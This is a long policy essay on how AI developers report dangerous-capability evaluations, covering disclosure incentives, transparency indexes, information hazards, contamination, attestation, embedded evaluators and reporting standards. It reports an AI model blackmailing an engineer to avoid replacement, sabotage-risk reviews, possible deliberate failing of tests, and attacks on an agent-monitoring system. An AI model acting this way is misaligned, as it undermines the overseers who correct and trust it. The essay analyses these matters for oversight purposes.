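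Unfavourable results can also help rivals, whose salespeople could show customers the page on which a company admits that its model misbehaves. Wan, Klyman and colleagues add that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits from people its model has harmed. Companies' disclosures fit these incentives. Of the 13 companies that Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored, 12 published tests of their models' capabilities, which help to sell the models, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

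A frightening result could also lead a government to restrict the product. Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. The institute does not say whether anything Anthropic had published prompted the order. If companies expect such orders, they will have a stronger reason to report less. But one of the main purposes of disclosure is to let governments act on evidence of danger, so the resulting harm to the company can't count against publication in the same way as the harm from a leaked trade secret.

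### The blackmail finding

A company that discloses more may also attract more criticism than one that says little. A well-known example is Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails showing that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

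The story spread widely, and people who turned to the report for details were surprised to find only a few lines about it. Anthropic had devoted about 30 pages to alignment, but it presumably hadn't expected this test to get so much attention. Some readers complained that they couldn't tell how serious the risk was or what the company had done about it.

The following month Anthropic published a much fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. Models from OpenAI and Google also resorted to blackmail. Claude had made headlines because Anthropic had looked for the behaviour and reported it, and a reader who knew only the original story could easily have concluded that Claude was unusually dangerous.

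This partly supports the companies' objection. Anthropic drew criticism for a problem that its rivals' models shared. But some critics said it had published too little, and more detail in the original report would have answered them. The comparison with other models probably did the most to put the finding in proportion, and Anthropic had to test its competitors' models itself to make it.

### A collective-action problem

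A simple model shows how these pressures could keep every company's reports brief, even if all of them would prefer a more open industry. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between a detailed report and a brief one. A detailed report is worth 2 points to each company, because both can learn from the tests and the public trusts the industry more. It costs the company that publishes it 3 points in work, lost secrets and criticism. The numbers are invented. Company A's total is then:

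| Company A's choice | If B's report is detailed | If B's report is brief |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed report | 1 | −1 |
| Brief report, no rule | 2 | 0 |
| Brief report, with a penalty of 2 | 0 | −2 |

Without a rule, each company does better with a brief report whatever the other does. Both therefore publish brief reports and get 0, although each would get 1 if both published in detail. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever a detailed report leaves its publisher worse off but the two companies better off in total. With a penalty of 2 points for brief reports, each company does better with a detailed report whatever the other does. Any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect.

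A common rule could also reduce the disadvantage of publishing in detail. Any critics who single out the more open company would have less reason to do so if every company reported the same tests. Suppose a detailed report loses a company 3 points when its rival's is brief, but only 1 point when both are detailed. Each company then gets 3 points if both publish in detail and would get only 2 by switching to a brief report, so the companies would need a reliable promise from each other but no fine.

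Frontier AI developers' record on promises isn't encouraging. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Pausing costs far more than publishing, so a company might break a promise to pause and still keep a promise to publish, but competition gives it a reason to break either.

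Competition law may be another obstacle to a private agreement. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to coordinate the pace of development. An agreement to publish the same details about safety tests seems much less likely to harm customers than an agreement to slow down, but a joint promise to hold back models until the reports were ready would be legally riskier. The accord, signed in September 2026, calls for six companies to meet regularly to establish safety standards, which may make such discussions easier. But it is voluntary, so on its own it does little to change the payoffs in the table.

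A legal rule would leave the companies it covered at a disadvantage against any it didn't, such as developers in another country. It would also achieve little if a company could comply by publishing a long report that never explained its conclusions.

The model doesn't explain everything companies do. Their 2025 scores in the transparency index range from 14 to 95 out of 100, whereas they should all disclose about equally little if competitive pressure determined how much they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much priority it gives to transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* draws the same conclusion.

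The model fits the largest American developers better. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, though Wan, Klyman and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates what its members disclose. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same mark on 85 of the 100 items. Competition may therefore limit how open the leading companies become, while leaving each of them some freedom to disclose less.

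### Whether openness pays

Some people predict instead that openness earns trust and brings in customers. The index gives this some support. The four companies that mainly sell to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about training data, risk tests and safeguards. IBM, which had the highest score in the index's history, advertises its models as trustworthy.

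This evidence is weak because the group has only four companies. Amazon, one of the four, scored 39. Another company refused to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses. It is also unclear from the figures whether openness attracted customers or customers demanded openness. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year, yet Wan, Klyman and colleagues describe it as the world's most valuable private company.

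Even if customers reward openness, they may not reward openness about catastrophic risk. A bank choosing a model wants to know whether the model will leak data or make mistakes. It has much less reason to pay for evidence about whether the model could help a stranger make a virus, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Market pressure is therefore likely to produce better reports on reliability than on catastrophic risk.

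### The record since 2025

In 2023 the leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. Transformer notes that some people argue this didn't oblige them to publish on the day of release, so Google may not have broken its promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro. That argument doesn't apply to OpenAI, which released GPT-4.1 without any system card. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and the file name of its model card is dated 20 August.

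The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of eight companies shows how much the contents of their reports varied. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 12 pages on its biological tests, covering the set-up, comparison scores and thresholds, but Anthropic ran no tests for chemical risk. OpenAI and Google also described their methods. xAI listed several benchmarks for Grok 4 but didn't relate the results to any level in a safety framework, and it reported nothing on whether the model could automate AI research. Meta stated that experts had designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but gave no details of the method. The institute found no description of dangerous capability tests for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

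Two indexes compare the companies more systematically. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores each company on whether it discloses enough about each of 100 items, which cover how it built its main model, the model itself and how people use it. Two researchers score each item independently, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. Companies can then contest their marks, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

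The *AI Safety Index* covers more than disclosure. For the edition of July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts chose their own weights, and Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. Eight companies appear in both indexes:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety index, 2026: overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
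|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | C | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | C+ | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | F | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | F | D |
| Mistral | 18 | F | F | D− |
| xAI | 14 | F | D− | D |

Neither index directly measures how well companies report dangerous capability tests. DeepSeek outscores Meta on transparency partly because it discloses more about the computing power behind its model. The information-sharing grade includes a company's stance on regulation and whether it answered the institute's survey. The risk assessment grade is more relevant because it covers dangerous capability tests, elicitation and outside review, but it depends on the quality of the testing as well as the reporting. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI score higher than the other five companies in both indexes, so their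 lead probably doesn't depend on one group's choice of criteria.

Only two of the 13 companies in the transparency index published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues conclude that models go through a wide range of evaluations, but outsiders can get only limited value from them.

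It is harder to tell whether companies have become more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41, down 17 points from 2024 but 4 points above 2023. Much of the fall could come from changes to the index. The researchers introduced 55 new items, kept only nine unchanged, and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which fell below the average. But some of the decline was real, since certain companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed earlier. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

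Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the latest safety index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it. In that index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Early signs suggest that legal duties may work better than promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. In the transparency index, companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't, probably because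 they were more open to begin with. The code came out while the scoring was under way, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues believe it had not yet affected how much companies disclosed.

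## Dangerous details, spoiled tests and confidential review

Even without competitors, a developer would have two good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation private. Some details could help an attacker, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models. Government institutes and charities that test models face the same problems. But each reason covers only certain details, and a company that cites one may withhold more than that reason justifies.

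### Information hazards

An *information hazard* is harm that could result from publishing true information. In a biological evaluation, the most obvious source is the test itself. Testers need an answer key to check whether a model gives correct advice about dangerous work, and that key could help an attacker whatever the model's score. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed information about how to acquire a weapon or complete critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens.

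Results can be hazardous too. A report might reveal that a certain kind of request gets past the safeguards of a model already on sale, or that the model is especially good at a step where amateurs usually fail. Even a report with no technical content could give someone the idea of using AI to plan an attack, a risk called an *attention hazard*. This worry was stronger when few people had heard of the idea. Anthropic now states openly that its best models can help someone with basic training make a known weapon, so hiding the details of a test does little to stop people from learning that this is possible.

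### Three tiers for biology

The largest American developers' industry body has proposed who should see what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, the general method, the models tested, a sample task, human scores, the main results and the level of risk, and the study's limitations |
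| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | The full description of the feared attack, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and elicitation |
| 3 | Those who protect the model against misuse, and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private question sets |

The Forum would share information with a wider audience only when it is highly confident that this will create no hazard. In many cases, the appropriate audience also depends on the results. For example, a developer would normally name the models it tested, but not if that pointed attackers to one with an unfixed weakness. It could describe the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

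In the running example, the developer would publish the score of 83, the human baseline, the general type of test and a sample question without the name of the virus. It would share its detailed reasons for thinking that 83 is or isn't alarming only with the trusted network, although the Forum allows a high-level public version of some of these reasons. It would also share in-depth methods only with that network, except for public benchmarks, which developers should report in full. The Forum would keep the methods of human uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private, even though such a study may be a developer's best evidence.

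The second tier therefore contains much of what Stein-Perlman complained was missing from the reports of 2025. Some of it belongs there, because a complete description of a feared attack is close to a plan for one, and a detailed interpretation could reveal which stage of the attack the model helps with most. But an attacker gains nothing from learning that the developer set its cut-off at 60 because science students score 60. OpenAI, a member of the Forum, published cut-offs and the reasons for them in its biological report on GPT-6 Astra, so at least one member seems to agree that publishing them is safe.

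Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation, but there wasn't enough agreement to put this in the first tier. Publishing them is risky because a prompt that greatly improves a model's score on a virology test might also help someone misuse the model. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools. Hours measure the developer's effort but not how well the elicitation worked. Readers would learn more from the number of attempts per question and the kinds of tools the model had, which would help an attacker little more than the hours would.

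### Should a claim of safety be more open?

The Forum also reports that some experts think a developer should be more open about every category of information when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability (an *inability claim*). Outsiders need the details to review the claim, and if the model does lack the capability, those details reveal less about how to cause harm. A developer whose model has crossed a threshold might instead publish little more than the overall level of risk.

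Outsiders' need to review the claim is the better reason, because wrongly claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability puts other people at risk, while wrongly claiming that it has one mostly harms the company. By this argument, OpenAI should have explained its claim that Astra is below the High threshold for AI self-improvement more fully than its claim that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, but it explained the cybersecurity claim more fully.

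The other reason assumes that the claim is true, which is what outsiders want to check. If the developer has underestimated its model, it will have published details about a model that can do harm. The answer key is also hazardous even if the model fails the test, because a person can read it without the model's help. So the argument supports more openness about scores, cut-offs and reasoning, which are fairly harmless even if the developer is mistaken. It doesn't support publishing the questions and answers.

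The rule is awkward to apply when a model falls between two thresholds. OpenAI counts Astra as High but not Critical in biology, so the same chapter contains both a finding of danger and an inability claim. When a developer admits a danger, readers need evidence that its safeguards work, but a full account of how testers broke them would teach others to do the same.

### Openness with exceptions

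ISED, the Canadian department whose guide supplied the figures of 83 and 87 out of 100, takes the opposite default, which is to publish as much as possible. It makes exceptions for datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial tests that could help malicious users, and questions that could leak into training data. Like the Forum, it distinguishes between three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer, who may need every detail to fix a problem.

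| Information | Frontier Model Forum | ISED |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the test | Public | Public, with a confidence interval in almost every case |
| What the score means and how far it generalises | Limitations public, detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public |
| Prompts and settings | Trusted networks, with general principles public | Public, unless they would help an attacker |
| Dangerous questions and answers | Private, or for trusted networks | Vetted recipients only, with a public description of how the evaluator built and checked the set |
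| A working way round the safeguards | Private until fixed or for a set period | The developer and trusted institutes |

The two sources largely agree about the most dangerous material but differ on a developer's detailed interpretation of its results. Under the Forum's approach, the developer withholds it unless there is a reason to publish. ISED expects the developer to publish it by default, and none of ISED's three exceptions obviously applies. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer. The Forum doesn't mention this in its tiers.

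Some of the difference is reasonable, because ISED wrote for evaluators of all kinds of AI systems and the Forum only for biology, where a mistake could kill many people. Neither gives an example of an attacker who used a published evaluation, but that is weak evidence that the risk is small, since such a case might never come to light. ISED's presumption seems better for the reasoning behind a verdict, because that reasoning is very useful to readers and it is usually hard to identify how it would help an attacker. The Forum's caution makes more sense for biological methods that nobody has yet examined for hazards.

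### Contamination

*Contamination* happens when test questions or answers enter a model's training data. The model can then recall answers without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. Evaluators often add a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test in their data and remove it. This works only if every copy keeps the string and every developer looks for it. ISED considers it difficult to keep any public material out of training sets.

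SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects, shows both the benefits and the risks of making test questions public. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in September.

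The two faults can make each other worse. A model that writes its own correct solution may fail a faulty test, while a model that has memorised the original programmer's solution passes. Success on such a problem could then reflect memory more than skill. Because the problems were public, anyone could look for the bad tests, as Glazunov and Brand did with Meta's cyber benchmark. If the benchmark had been private, models would have been less likely to memorise it, but fewer people could have caught the marking errors.

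In a test for dangerous capabilities, contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A low score therefore remains reassuring, but a high score becomes ambiguous, and a developer can blame contamination for any result it dislikes. A developer could also train its model to refuse or fail the published questions. This would lower the score without reducing the underlying ability, so the result would be falsely reassuring.

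### Ways to protect a test

One remedy, proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is for developers to publish at least one question with its answer, blacking out the dangerous parts. Their sample still shows roughly what the question asks for, how long the hidden passages of the answer are, and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. This gives readers a good idea of the kind of test it is, but the developer picks the example, and one question can't show whether the others have correct answers. McCaslin and colleagues therefore give full marks only if the developer also states whether the example is representative.

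Another is to hold some questions back. An evaluator can publish part of a test and compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. Suppose the developer in the example had written 200 questions, published 100 of them at random and kept the rest. A later model gets 83% of the public questions right and 65% of the private ones. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

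This gives 18 ± 12 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck, and contamination is a likely explanation. If the developer had kept only 20 questions and the model had answered 13 correctly (also 65%), the interval would be 18 ± 22 points and the gap could easily be chance.

ISED gives a further reason to hold back a large share of the questions. A developer can use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. This could also raise the model's score on the private questions, shrinking the gap between public and private scores that would have revealed the problem. ISED says evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

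SecureBio keeps a private set of questions for each of its tests and regularly runs models on it. It doesn't give companies the answers, forbids them to train on any part of the private sets, and reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on particular questions. But readers need results for each question to compare models properly or find mistakes in the answer key. Publishing those results under anonymous question numbers would let readers compare models without revealing the questions, though readers still couldn't check the answers.

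The easiest remedy is to describe who wrote the questions, what experience they had, and whether anyone else checked the answers. ISED suggests adding invented examples similar to the real questions. None of this reveals an answer or spoils a question, so neither reason for secrecy justifies leaving it out. But readers have to take the description on trust, and even a careful-sounding one can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, despite its name, contained at least 82 problems with faulty tests.

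None of these remedies lets the public check the answers to a dangerous test, because checking them requires reading the actual questions. Someone with permission to see the questions has to do it instead.

### How attestation works

McCaslin and colleagues propose *attestation* for this purpose. It has four steps:

1. The developer decides that a detail, such as its set of 100 questions, is too sensitive to publish.
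2. It gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute.
3. The independent body examines it and writes a statement of what it saw and concluded.
4. The developer includes the statement in its model report and specifies what information it shared.

A developer that does all this loses no marks on the STREAM checklist for leaving the detail out. Much then depends on what the statement confirms. In the example, a useful one might confirm that two virologists had checked all 100 answers, that 70 questions concerned techniques an attacker would need, and that the developer had registered its cut-off of 60 before running the test. A statement that said only "We have received the questions" would show no more than that the questions exist.

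METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a much fuller example. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. It gave METR the complete report, including five passages it had removed from the public version. METR considered what kind of material the passages contained, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for removing them were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the removed text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

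METR found that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one. Anthropic had labelled one passage as a matter of public safety and the other four as intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Companies often black out passages in safety reports for reasons other than danger to the public.

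METR also asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised the report in response. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to carry out covert sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers of Anthropic's report couldn't have drawn either conclusion, because the report didn't mention the problems.

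### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The developer normally chooses its own reviewer, and readers seldom learn how. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, some by developers and some by outside organisations. It scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how thoroughly the report covered each of nine topics. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but 0.35 for the access and resources they had and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the evaluators were selected and paid.

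Only three of the 20 reports gave any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and that information was mostly about the people who supplied human baselines. None of the reports by METR or the government institutes scored a point for integrity. The scale is crude and the sample is small, and reviewers may have been independent even if their report scored low for omitting this information. But readers of an attestation need to know how independent the reviewer is, and they couldn't tell from most of these reports.

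Evaluators have since written their own standard, AEF-1. SecureBio developed it with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, and has published how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety training or filters, discloses which versions it got, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses the funding. Companies see its reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

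These rules deal with most of the omissions that Staufer and colleagues found. They can't guarantee access, though, because a company can offer less than SecureBio asks for. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its research. An evaluator in this position doesn't depend on a company's money, but it could still lose this access by offending the company.

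### Reviewers inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would see how a company develops its models and could question staff, while an ordinary outside tester sees only a nearly finished model for a few weeks. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month also calls for an independent auditor or evaluator.

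The terms took longer to settle. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies at first wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information but can't veto its findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

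METR had much weaker rights in its review seven months earlier, when Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. Anthropic used its control only to have METR reword one minor point. But even an unused veto causes problems, because a reviewer may soften its criticism to get it published, and the public can't tell whether the company has suppressed other reviews. Anthropic reduced the second problem by letting METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

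Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, with different rights to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists only METR at the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. Its own principles give it control over what it writes, but that is of little use to the public if Anthropic can block publication. Anthropic told Reuters it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. For now, the evaluator checking the subject with the most serious information hazards has the weakest right to publish, which may be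 deliberate. Requiring approval only for hazardous details would give the same protection.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, raises a more familiar conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and cannot, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. Accenture would fail that condition, so either the condition doesn't apply to every evaluator or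 the plans have changed.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they had lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, the case shows why METR wants any agreement to include private interviews with staff. Employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, however many documents the evaluator can open. OpenAI does let outsiders examine some of its systems. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's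 system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them away, whereas Anthropic has let METR in voluntarily. Audits required by statute would be closer to the banking model.

### Time and secrecy

Even a reviewer with good access may report too late to affect a release. METR began its official review of the sabotage report on 11 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was already on sale, sent Anthropic a first draft two weeks later and published on 12 March. It admitted that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to consider that evidence for Opus 4.6, but anyone reviewing a model before its release wouldn't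 have it.

Reviews of later reports have taken longer. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Opus 5.5 and referred readers to the August report for its argument about misalignment. Readers then waited four weeks for METR's assessment of that argument. However, METR published a summary of its own tests of Opus 5.5 on the day the model came out, so short reports can be ready at release when the evaluator gets access beforehand.

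Confidential review also gives more people access to the secrets. METR (2026) describes precautions such as approved devices and limits on which researchers can read which models' transcripts. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably limit the number of reviewers and what they see because of this risk, but the risk is a poor reason to have no reviewers. Each reviewer needs only the details relevant to its task. SecureBio, for example, can check the answers to a virology test without knowing how a model is built.

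### A supplement to publication

The companies mostly describe outside review as an addition to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that third-party assessments can confirm a developer's claims or add expertise "in appropriate contexts", which leaves the developer to decide which contexts are appropriate. Whether outside review could replace publication depends on what the developer withholds.

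Attestation, a public statement from someone who has read the confidential material, has to replace publication for answer keys, methods of defeating safeguards and unrepaired weaknesses. Publishing these could cause the harm that the tests are meant to prevent, so attestation is the best evidence that outsiders can get. It can also cover a private question set that would be harmless to publish but useless for testing afterwards. The developer could release those questions after it retires the test.

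Scores, cut-offs, falsification conditions and the main steps of the argument rarely contain anything hazardous, and publishing them spoils no test. A reviewer's approval is a poor substitute for publishing them, because the public can't check the reviewer's judgement without seeing the same material, and has to trust the reviewer's competence as well as the company's. In one small example from its sabotage review, METR dropped an objection after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. The review doesn't include the explanation, so readers can't tell whether it should have satisfied METR.

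The public can still check a good deal when both the developer and the reviewer publish. Anthropic wrote in the sabotage report that none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, even with better tools. METR compared this with the system card, which showed that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. Both documents were public, so anyone could have made the comparison, but it took a careful reviewer to draw attention to it.

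In May METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, that the survey was weak evidence in any case, and that the report didn't adequately support its claim. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report to go on. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If Anthropic had shown its evidence only to METR and told the public that an independent reviewer agreed with its conclusion, that would have been true, but the public wouldn't have known that METR's agreement rested mostly on other evidence.

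## Reporting standards and how far reports meet them

A developer that agrees to publish its results and reasoning still has to decide which details to include. If each developer decides for itself, reports are hard to compare and readers may not notice what is missing. A reporting standard could solve this problem if it is a written list of items, a recognised body has agreed to it, it is specific enough for outsiders to grade a report against, and people use it.

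Medicine has such a standard in CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials that many journals ask authors to follow. AI evaluations have at least five candidates. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is the only one written for dangerous capability evaluations. Two come from official bodies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide from January 2026. *Best Practice*, a guide from July 2026, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The other two have similar names but work differently. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form for developers to fill in, while *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that compiles a record from results already published.

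| Candidate | Written list | Recognised body | Specific enough to grade against | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes, 28 criteria | No, though its authors consulted 23 experts | Yes, with a scoring rule | Researchers have graded three reports with it |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Yes, a list of practices | Yes, but only as a draft | Only loosely | The international network built its guide on it |
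| International network's guide | Partly, as advice for each stage of testing | Yes | Partly, and not on interpretation | Too recent to judge |
| EvalCards | Yes, a form | No | Only on whether the developer filled it in | Its authors completed three examples |
| Evaluation Cards | Yes, 28 fields | No | Yes, automatically | Its authors applied it to 5,816 models |

None of the five clearly passes all four tests. The official guides have the authority that STREAM lacks, but they are much less useful for judging whether a company has justified its claim that a model is safe.

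### What STREAM asks for

STREAM has eight authors, including staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the AI governance research institute GovAI. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written in 2024. The three lead authors each wrote a draft and then merged them. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people also used a nearly finished version to grade two recent model reports, to see whether different graders would reach similar conclusions.

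The 28 criteria fall into six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which kind of attack the test relates to, which scores would rule the capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and in what format, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed |
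| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored and under what conditions, or why there is no human baseline and what replaces it |
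| Results interpretation | 5 | The verdict and the evidence for it, falsification conditions, a forecast for coming months, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

A grader applies the first five categories to each test separately and the last one once to the whole report. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. A report gets 0 on a criterion if it misses any part of the minimum, 0.5 if it meets the whole minimum, and 1 if it also meets most or all of the further requirements.

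Suppose the developer in the running example published this:

> We gave the model 100 multiple-choice questions about failed laboratory experiments. It answered 83% correctly (95% confidence interval 74–89%), compared with 65% for virologists. We conclude that it remains below our biological threshold.

On three of the criteria, the grades would be:

| Criterion | Minimum | Needed for full credit | Grade |
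|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | How many questions the model answered | If they came from a longer test, its length and how the developer chose them | 1 |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs | 0.5 |
| Falsification condition | Which results would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance | 0 |

The developer could raise the second grade to 1 by adding "We ran the test five times," but raising the third takes more thought. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer lists five possible findings and says that any three of them would have put the model in a higher risk tier. For example, the model might score above the expert average on at least two benchmarks, or novices might do at least 30 percentage points better with its help. The developer had sent this list to the British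 and American AI institutes before testing.

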